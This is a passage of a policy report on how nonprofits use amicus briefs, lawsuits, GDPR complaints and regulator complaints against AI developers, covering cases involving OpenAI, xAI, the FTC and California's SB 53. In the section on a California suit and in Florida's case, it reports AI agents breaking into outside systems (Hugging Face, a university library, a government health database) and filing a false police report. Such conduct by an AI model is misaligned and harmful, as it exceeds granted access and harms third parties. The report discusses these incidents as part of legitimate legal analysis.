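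This finding is encouraging for groups arguing against a company, because it suggests that a brief may help most before a judge who seems unsympathetic. A sympathetic judge was likely to agree anyway. However, the sample is more than 20 years old and leaves out unpublished decisions, which are the majority.

State courts hear much of the litigation about contracts, consumer protection and company law. In 2024 Bunting and Stein published an analysis of amicus briefs in business cases in California, Delaware, Nevada, New York and Texas from 2005 to 2022. They had to collect the briefs by hand because state courts have no searchable record of them.

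| Who filed | Briefs | Share of all briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Business and trade associations | 558 | 49% |
| Public interest advocacy groups | 203 | 18% |
| Companies and industry | 200 | 18% |
| Individuals, including professors | 117 | 10% |
| Government agencies | 56 | 5% |
| Unions | 3 | under 1% |

Bunting and Stein combine the first two categories as "lobbying groups", and business associations filed 73.3% of the briefs from these groups. The US Chamber of Commerce alone filed 77 briefs, more than a third as many as all the public interest groups together. Some of the public interest groups are also friendly to business, such as the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets.

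The side that a lobbying group supported won 55.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for sides supported by other filers. Bunting and Stein see this as a sign that organised interests have an outsized influence on courts. However, their comparison doesn't show that business beats nonprofits, because the lobbying groups include both. As in the Supreme Court studies, experienced organisations may also be better at choosing cases their side was already likely to win. The count of briefs is more solid evidence that judges in business law cases hear from industry's supporters far more often than from its critics.

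### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a federal trial court in California in August 2024. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and given it tens of millions of dollars, and he claimed its leaders had broken a promise to run it for the public's benefit. He then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from moving to a for-profit structure until the case was over.

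To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that fairness favours him and that the injunction is in the public interest. Encode's brief, filed on December 27, 2024, concentrated on the public interest. This was a sensible choice because Musk, the plaintiff, owned a rival AI company, which made him a less credible advocate for the public.

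Encode made several arguments:

- OpenAI was a charity with a legal duty to put its mission first. It planned to hand control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance any public benefit against its shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company owe no duty to the public.
- OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Encode doubted that a company with a duty to investors could legally keep that promise.
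- Control over the development of AGI was itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

Microsoft opposed the brief, according to Law360's list of filings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, along with one from Delaware's attorney general, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

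On March 4, 2025, the judge refused the injunction. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she found that Musk had no contract or gift document setting out conditions, only emails. She called it "a toss-up" whether those emails had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his money for the agreed purpose. If they had, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. For that reason, she offered an early trial on this part of the case in autumn 2025.

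The order contains no evidence that Encode's brief contributed to any of this. Encode filed it before the ruling, and the judge agreed that the public might have a great deal at stake, but she cited neither amicus brief and used none of the three arguments above. When she discussed the public interest, she relied on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which Musk had attached to his complaint. Her point about harm to taxpayers, whose money subsidises charitable donations, came from an exchange with his lawyers at the hearing. The law already required her to consider the public interest. Encode may still have helped her see the case as more than a quarrel between rivals, and perhaps made her readier to offer an early trial.

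Some commentators thought the order would still help OpenAI's critics. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the judge had made a point of signalling that the case could have merit if the right person brought it, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly had the right to do so. The Forum post argues against this reading on the grounds that almost everything the judge wrote about the public interest depended on whether a trust existed. Its writer, who is not a lawyer, thinks AI safety supporters have an "overly rosy view" of litigation. The text of the order mostly supports the post's reading. The judge had to discuss the public interest as part of a four-part test, whether or not she wanted to signal anything about the case. However, she did not have to offer an early trial, and the offer suggests she took the issue seriously.

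#### The former employees

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief of their own. They accused the company of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had drawn them to it, and one called Sam Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

They knew far more about OpenAI than Encode did, yet the judge declined their brief. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. OpenAI was asking her to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law,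 so more facts from outsiders are of little use.

Timing may explain why Encode succeeded where the employees failed. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, another Forum post, notes that Encode wrote its brief on whether to halt the restructuring while the judge was still deciding that question, whereas the employees wrote after she had decided it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post adds that Musk could have asked the employees to give evidence directly, and that an amicus brief should not be used to get around the rules on evidence.

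Two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, eventually testified at the trial, where OpenAI's lawyers could challenge their accounts. A nonprofit in contact with former employees may therefore help a lawsuit more by introducing them to the plaintiff's lawyers than by putting their stories in a brief.

#### The verdict

The early trial did not take place in 2025. In January 2026 the judge rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. The trial began in late April, after OpenAI had restructured on terms agreed with the two attorneys general.

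On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline and did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

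Encode could not have changed this, because the deadline depended on when Musk learned, or should have learned, what OpenAI was doing, and a youth organisation had no special knowledge of that. The danger was visible a year earlier, in the same 2025 order that excluded the former employees. OpenAI had argued that the time limit on Musk's fraud claim began to run in 2019, when Altman told him about the first for-profit entity. The judge considered the argument but said she could not yet decide the point.

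An amicus depends on the plaintiff's case, including any defects unrelated to the issue the amicus cares about. Before paying for a brief, a group should ask a lawyer whether the plaintiff sued in time and has the right to sue. The group might still file in a weak case if no better one exists, but it should expect less from the brief.

The verdict left OpenAI's critics without a ruling they could use. No court has decided whether the founders' promises created a charitable trust, so neither Encode nor OpenAI can cite the case to settle that question. The jury found that Musk sued too late, but not that anyone else would be too late. The critics did get the trial evidence that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition relied on, but Musk's lawyers did more than any amicus to produce it.

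Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he met the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Amici could ask to file again on appeal, but the judges would have to address the deadline before reaching any issue Encode wrote about.

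### Fifty-six briefs on copyright

A case that has drawn many more amicus briefs is still undecided. The New York Times, the Authors Guild and other copyright owners are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York for training AI models on their work without permission. The companies answer that this is "fair use", which copyright law allows. In September 2026 the parties asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule on the question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he approved 56 amicus briefs on November 6.

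The number of amicus briefs in the OpenAI copyright litigation is probably a record, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Her organisation, the nonprofit Authors Alliance, filed one of them. The group opposes the plaintiffs' theory of "market dilution", which holds that large amounts of AI-generated writing can harm authors even if the writing copies no particular book. It also warns that a rule made for AI would spread to other technologies.

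Most of the briefs support the copyright owners, according to Harfield (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group. If trial judges respond to amicus briefs as the Supreme Court did in Kearney and Merrill's data, that majority will not help the owners much.

The number of briefs makes it harder for a small group to get its own read. The brief from Wikimedia, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, is 5,831 words long, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). Fifty-six briefs of that length would total about 325,000 words, on top of the parties' own filings.

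Wikimedia's brief does more than back one side. It argues that training a model on copied pages is fair use, but that a chatbot which fetches a page to answer a question must obey the page's licence, for example by crediting the source. If Judge Stein draws the same line, Wikimedia can plausibly claim to have influenced him, provided that neither the parties nor the other 55 amici also proposed it.

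## When a group has a right to sue or to demand a decision

Judge Stein can decide the copyright case without mentioning Wikimedia's brief or any of the other 55, but he has to address the New York Times's claims because it is suing over its own articles. A party has powers that an amicus lacks, including the power to bargain. A company that would ignore a nonprofit's letter may make concessions to end a lawsuit.

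Most small groups can't get these rights, because they campaign about dangers to the public, and courts normally hear only plaintiffs who have been harmed themselves.

### The federal test for standing

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court set out the test that every plaintiff in federal court must meet. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury of its own or face an imminent one. The defendant's conduct must cause the injury, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to repair or prevent it.

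A group suing over catastrophic risk from AI would struggle to meet this test. A nonprofit might fear that a new model will help terrorists make a biological weapon, but it shares that danger with everyone else, and the attack may never happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that a feared injury must be "certainly impending", although it has accepted a "substantial risk" in some cases. Causation is also hard to show, because the terrorists' choices would come between the company's conduct and the harm. And an order against one company might not redress the injury if a rival was about to release an equally capable model.

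Advocacy groups used to rely on a different kind of injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Court let a fair housing organisation sue a property company whose staff had lied to Black people about vacant flats. The organisation ran a housing counselling service, and the lies made that work harder. Lower courts then let many other groups sue because they had diverted money and staff from their usual work to respond to a defendant's actions.

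*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) closed most of that route. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The associations said they had spent heavily on studies, petitions and public education at the expense of other priorities. The Court held unanimously that the plaintiffs had no standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did. He called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it. He also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, reasoning that some disputes are for elected officials to resolve.

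If an AI safety group with four staff drops a planned report and spends three months exposing flaws in a new model, the salaries it pays for that work are not an injury under the 2024 ruling, however large they are. The group would have a better case if the company's AI agents had broken into its computers. It might also have a better case if it ran an advice service for people choosing a chatbot and the company had given it false test results, which would resemble *Havens*.

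An organisation can also sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case relates to its purpose and the members do not need to take part individually. This helps a residents' association more than a research nonprofit that has donors and newsletter readers but no members.

Standing also limits the right to petition an agency. The petition over greenhouse gases succeeded in the Supreme Court in 2007 because Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to rising seas, had joined the case. The Court did not decide whether the private groups could have sued without the state.

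### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

State law was another obstacle for OpenAI's critics, as it normally leaves enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general. It does so because a charity has no shareholders to sue directors who abandon that purpose, and its intended beneficiaries may be all of humanity. The usual justification for excluding the public is that a charity would waste its money on lawyers if anyone could sue it.

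The exceptions are narrow. For nonprofits formed in California, the state's Corporations Code allows suits by the charity itself, an officer, a director, or someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. It also allows suits by a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue. The relator typically pays for the case, and the attorney general can end it. A group can therefore offer the attorney general free legal work, but it can't sue as a relator if the attorney general doesn't want the case brought. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so lawyers could dispute which state's rules apply, but Delaware also relies mainly on its attorney general to bring such cases.

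Elon Musk reached trial because he claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust. A nonprofit that had given OpenAI nothing could not have made that claim. Public Citizen instead wrote repeatedly to California's attorney general. In *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, it describes a letter that cited Musk's allegations in asking for an investigation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware eventually got OpenAI to accept conditions, but no outsider could have forced them to act.

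### The suit to stop new AI models

In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in a California state court, where the federal test for standing does not apply.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under it over a violation of almost any other law. A private plaintiff can win an order to stop the practice and get back money the defendant took, but can't win damages or civil penalties.

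Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that the practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court read this requirement broadly in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and the court held that this could be enough. The spending must serve a genuine mission that the organisation already had, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. So the kind of spending that didn't establish standing in the mifepristone case may be enough in California.

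That ruling gives the four nonprofits their most obvious argument for standing. They would need to show that the companies' conduct made them spend staff time they would otherwise have spent on other work. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, could perhaps point to work it put aside. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, since a defendant can argue that responding to AI companies is its purpose.

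#### What the nonprofits allege

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs describe five practices as unlawful:

- letting AI improve itself over and over
- trying to build AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
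- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. As Swenson reported, they want the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

Almost all the evidence near the start of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* was already public. The plaintiffs begin with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They add that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' own warnings. Days before the suit, for example, Anthropic had told potential investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A group without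 inside sources could have collected all of this from news reports and company filings.

The legal team includes Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The four plaintiffs share a case that none of the smaller ones could easily run alone.

#### How the companies may respond

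The companies will probably argue that no statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs have no violation to sue over. This objection is weaker against the hacking claim, because computer crime laws already prohibit unauthorised access. But the companies can answer that those laws apply to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and that no employee told the agents to break in. The nuisance argument might avoid that problem, but the companies would say that a possible future disaster is not yet a nuisance.

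The companies can also ask the judge to leave the matter to legislators. California courts sometimes decline to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to make complicated economic policy, and halting AI development would be a very large policy decision for a trial judge. The companies may add that in SB 53 California chose to make developers publish safety information rather than ban their products. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that a practice is protected only if legislators actually permitted it, not if they merely failed to prohibit it. The companies would probably also raise constitutional objections, including free speech and the limits on one state's power to regulate national commerce.

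A complete freeze therefore looks very unlikely, but the plaintiffs could still gain from a partial success. A judge unwilling to halt an industry might order a company to keep its agents off the internet during dangerous tests. If only the hacking claim survived, the plaintiffs could demand internal incident reports, which may be more useful to AI safety groups than the ruling.

According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by November 13, the day after the plaintiffs filed the complaint. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first responses were not due until about mid-December.

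#### Public enforcers have an easier start

Florida's attorney general doesn't have to show that OpenAI cost his office any money. His complaint cites the office's statutory power to enforce the state's consumer law in the public interest. In September the office asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, but Bot Mutiny reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Reuters the company paused training its most capable models after the filing and would wait for additional safeguards. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems by then, so the company may have had other reasons to pause.

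A few places treat nonprofits more like public enforcers. Washington, DC's consumer law lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of consumers even if it has lost nothing itself. Groups have begun suing technology companies in the city's courts. Tech Justice Law, a legal nonprofit, listed the Consumer Federation of America's suit there against Meta as active in April 2026.

### xAI's gas turbines

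Environmental law offers private groups much firmer rights. The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue a polluter for violating the act. The plaintiff usually has to warn the polluter, the state and the EPA 60 days in advance, which gives officials time to act. The plaintiff can't sue over a violation that the government is already diligently prosecuting in court. A judge can order the polluter to stop, to pay the US Treasury penalties of more than $100,000 a day, and to cover the plaintiff's legal costs.

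Plaintiffs still need constitutional standing, but a person who breathes a power plant's exhaust has an obvious injury. An organisation with members living nearby can sue on their behalf.

#### Memphis

xAI, Musk's AI company, began running gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to power its Colossus data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, complained to the county health department that August that the turbines had no air permits. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. SELC later counted as many as 35 at the site, and in June it gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP. On July 2 the health department granted the permit for 15.

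The notice of a lawsuit can't have caused xAI's permit application, which came five months earlier. SELC's first complaint could have contributed, and so could improved access to the electricity grid, since local business leaders had said in May that xAI would remove about half the turbines as a new substation took over. SELC probably helped to turn the turbines into a public issue and may have made regulators more careful, but the permit still allowed xAI to burn gas in a neighbourhood where residents had objected to it.

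#### Southaven

xAI then built a second plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP gave notice of a suit in February 2026. In March the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines. On April 14 the national NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued over 27 turbines that, they allege, xAI and a subsidiary had installed and run between August and December 2025 without permits or the best available pollution controls, according to Jones's *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026). The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* notes.

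The Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing that the Constitution allowed it to dismiss a private suit enforcing federal law. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but not dismiss it on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Accepting the department's argument could have weakened citizen suits under other environmental statutes too.

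On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own attempt to dismiss the case. She held that the plaintiffs had standing under the Act, that the turbines did not fall under Mississippi's exemption for "mobile sources", and that the citizen-suit provision was constitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had separately asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying the US military relied on its Grok model for targeting. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

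The case shows that a private organisation can keep a claim alive against both an AI company and the federal government when a statute clearly gives it the right to sue. A group with five employees may not be able to do the same. The NAACP is a national organisation, and its lawyers come from SELC and Earthjustice, which are large legal nonprofits. A small residents' group would need similar lawyers willing to work for free.

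A win would also not limit what xAI's models can do. The court could make xAI shut down unpermitted turbines or install better pollution controls, and the resulting power shortage might delay training, but xAI could then buy cleaner equipment and continue. That would be a victory for people in Southaven worried about their lungs, but a group worried about superintelligence would gain at most a short delay.

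### Complaints under European data protection law

In Europe, a group can sometimes demand a decision without first going to court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people four relevant rights:

- **Article 77** lets a person complain to a national data protection authority about misuse of their personal data.
- **Article 78** lets the person take the authority to court over its decision, or if it fails to handle the complaint or report on progress within three months.
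- **Article 79** lets the person sue the company directly.
- **Article 80** lets a qualified nonprofit do these things on the person's behalf. Countries may also allow nonprofits to act without a named person.

A nonprofit therefore needs one affected individual but doesn't need to have been injured itself. This right is much stronger than the complaint procedure in the EU's AI Act. But a right to a decision doesn't guarantee a penalty, because the EU's top court ruled in 2024 that an authority may find a violation without imposing a fine.

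#### What noyb's complaints produced

noyb, a privacy nonprofit in Vienna, has used these rights against ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. It argued that OpenAI was processing inaccurate data and would not give the man proper access to the information it held about him.

According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement within a month of the complaint and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. In June OpenAI sent the complainant a reply that noyb considered incomplete. The authority withheld one of OpenAI's letters as confidential, then acknowledged that it had already given noyb the full document. In September it decided that the case wasn't for Austria alone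 to handle. The Irish Data Protection Commission moved the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending that December, 19 months after noyb filed it.

A second complaint concerned a more serious error. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. In March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him in Norway under Article 80. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. Newer versions of ChatGPT, which could search the web, had already stopped repeating the story, so the complaint did not cause this change. By the end of June the Irish authority had taken the lead on the case. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, with no new entries for more than a year.

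Neither complaint has produced a published decision. noyb can sue a regulator that does nothing, but it must then pay for a second case to get an answer in the first. The backlog extends beyond OpenAI, and noyb lists 408 of its 890 cases as pending.

#### The Italian regulator's case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster, and without a complaint from noyb. Its fining decision traces the investigation to press reports about a fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). Ten days after the fault, the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

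The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR.

The court objected that the Garante no longer had authority over the case. When a company has an establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland recognised the Dublin subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024, after the Garante had opened formal proceedings but before it reached a decision. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland at that point, as several other regulators had done.

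Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 data breach within 72 hours. That deadline passed a day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can gain power over conduct that had already ended by then. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, however, expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged violations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

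The Garante's fine had been the only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch. Regulators in France and Poland also received complaints, but neither has published a final decision. The early ban changed ChatGPT far more than the later fine did. A nonprofit can ask for an urgent ban but can't impose one.

The evidence that complaints make a difference is slightly stronger in cases about other AI companies. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries about a week earlier, which may have added pressure, but the Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the pause to intensive talks with the Irish regulator. That August, the regulator went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. noyb filed its complaints about Grok several days later, so they could not have prompted the case.

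### Comparing the three routes

The costs below are rough estimates.

| | California consumer suit | Clean Air Act suit | GDPR complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the group | Lawyers, possibly for years | Lawyers and pollution experts; a losing polluter may have to repay them | Weeks of staff time, plus lawyers if the regulator stalls |
| Speed so far | Filed in November 2026; no ruling reported | Six and a half months from filing to surviving a motion to dismiss | No decision after 19 and 20 months in noyb's two ChatGPT cases |
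| Possible remedy | An order to stop a practice | An order to stop illegal pollution, and penalties paid to the Treasury | An order to correct or delete data or stop processing it, and sometimes a fine |
| Match with catastrophic AI risk | Very close | Poor, except as a source of delay | Limited to the use of personal data |

The claim closest to what AI safety groups fear has the weakest legal basis, because legislators have written detailed rules about air pollution and personal data but have not prohibited building dangerous AI. A GDPR complaint is the cheapest option for a small group, and suits one concerned mainly with false statements or the use of people's data for training. A group near a data centre may do better with the Clean Air Act if it can find free lawyers. The California suit makes most sense for a group that would value the publicity and internal documents even if it lost.

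Legislators could give AI safety groups a stronger claim by adding a citizen-suit provision to an AI law. California's SB 53 does not have one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties if a developer breaks the law's safety reporting rules.

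## When a regulator is free to ignore a complaint

A nonprofit that thinks an AI developer has broken SB 53 can take its evidence to California's attorney general, but he does not have to act on it. Lawyers call this freedom "enforcement discretion". Nearly every regulator has it, because none has enough staff to pursue every violation it hears about.

### Why courts rarely step in

The leading American case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency without dissent, and the majority held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

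The majority reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win the case and whether its staff have more urgent work, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those choices. It added that an agency coerces nobody when it does nothing, and that prosecutors have long had similar discretion over whom to charge.

The presumption does not apply if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court did not decide whether it applies when an agency wrongly believes it has no power over the matter, or adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. An agency that ignores one complaint about one company is unlikely to be in any of these situations.

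Regulators have less freedom to refuse to write a rule than to refuse to enforce one. In the greenhouse gas petitioners' case in 2007, the Supreme Court said that refusals to write a rule are less common, depend more often on law than on facts, and must be explained. So a group that asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to act against OpenAI has no right to an answer. It would have that right if it petitioned the FTC for a rule on AI companies' safety claims, though the answer might take years.

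Congress can let complainants challenge the lawfulness of a dismissal in court, as federal election law does for complaints to the Federal Election Commission. However, a federal appeals court has refused to review some dismissals that rested on the commission's discretion. *Heckler* does not bind state courts interpreting state law, but those courts are also reluctant to order an attorney general to sue.

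### What a complaint can still do

The same discretion lets a regulator act on a tip from anyone. A complainant does not have to show an injury, have members or hire a lawyer, so a complaint is one of the few tools open to a group worried about a danger that has not yet hurt anybody.

A good complaint saves the regulator work. A nonprofit that has spent a month comparing a company's promises with its published test results can give an overstretched investigator a file they would not have had time to assemble. The nonprofit can usually supply only public facts, but the regulator can then demand private ones from the company.

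A complaint can also supply a legal theory. No federal statute forbids building a dangerous AI model, but the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company falsely says it monitors its models constantly, the FTC can sue over that statement without proving how dangerous the models are. AI safety groups can often restate a fear about the future as a claim about a broken promise, a kind of claim officials already know how to handle.

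If the group publishes its complaint, journalists and legislators can use it, and the company can no longer say that nobody warned it. If the predicted harm occurs, officials may also have to explain why they did nothing. That prospect probably worries an elected attorney general more than an agency lawyer, but it worries neither if the complaint drew no attention.

Regulators have sometimes taken substantial action after a complaint. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC about Google Buzz, a social network that exposed some Gmail users' contacts. A year later Google settled with the FTC and accepted independent privacy audits for 20 years. But Buzz had caused an outcry within days of its launch, so the FTC had reason to investigate even without the complaint.

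### The 2023 complaint about ChatGPT

Marc Rotenberg, who led that organisation at the time, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a small research and advocacy nonprofit in Washington. On March 30, 2023, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then the company's newest model. CAIDP called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own account of GPT-4's risks and judged the company against AI guidance the FTC had already published.

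In July 2023 the Washington Post revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published the agency's 20-page civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had harmed people's reputations. It asked how the company dealt with false statements about real people, and it asked about a fault in March 2023 that exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

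CAIDP had asked for an investigation, and one was under way within four months. Its claim to have influenced the FTC appears to pass the timing part of the attribution test, though the FTC has not said publicly when or why it began looking at OpenAI. The claim is much weaker on specificity, because the FTC raises privacy and misleading statements in many technology cases, and it did not order a halt to releases, the request that set CAIDP's complaint apart.

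The inquiry also had other likely causes. The data fault came ten days before the complaint, Italy's regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT over similar concerns, and Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was publicly arguing for tougher oversight of AI. CAIDP may have helped shape the inquiry or speed it up, but the FTC would quite possibly have opened it anyway. No public finding or penalty seems to have followed, and OpenAI kept releasing models.

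### What SB 53 requires

In 2023 CAIDP had to argue from a general ban on deception. SB 53 gives complainants something more definite. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it
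- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments it made under the framework
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

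The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. Members of the public, including nonprofits, can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they have no right to make anyone act on those reports.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the act. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The act sets few standards for how safe a model must be and leaves developers to choose most of their own rules, so a developer that promises less has less to violate. But the promises and the model reports are both public, so an outsider with no access to the company can compare them.

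### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had one employee in 2025, made that comparison for OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported the results on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. The framework says OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI will place the model in one of three tiers, each of which commits the company to specific safeguards.

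OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the accompanying reports gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. A spokesperson called the framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach and said the newer document explains how the company's practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older policy does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had warned about most loudly.

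The Midas Project seems to be right that the tiers are missing from the reports, and anyone can check this. It is less certain that the omission breaks the law. If OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them, it followed the framework, and the dispute is about whether its reports summarised the assessments as SB 53 requires. If it never assessed loss of control under the new framework, its reply does not really address the accusation.

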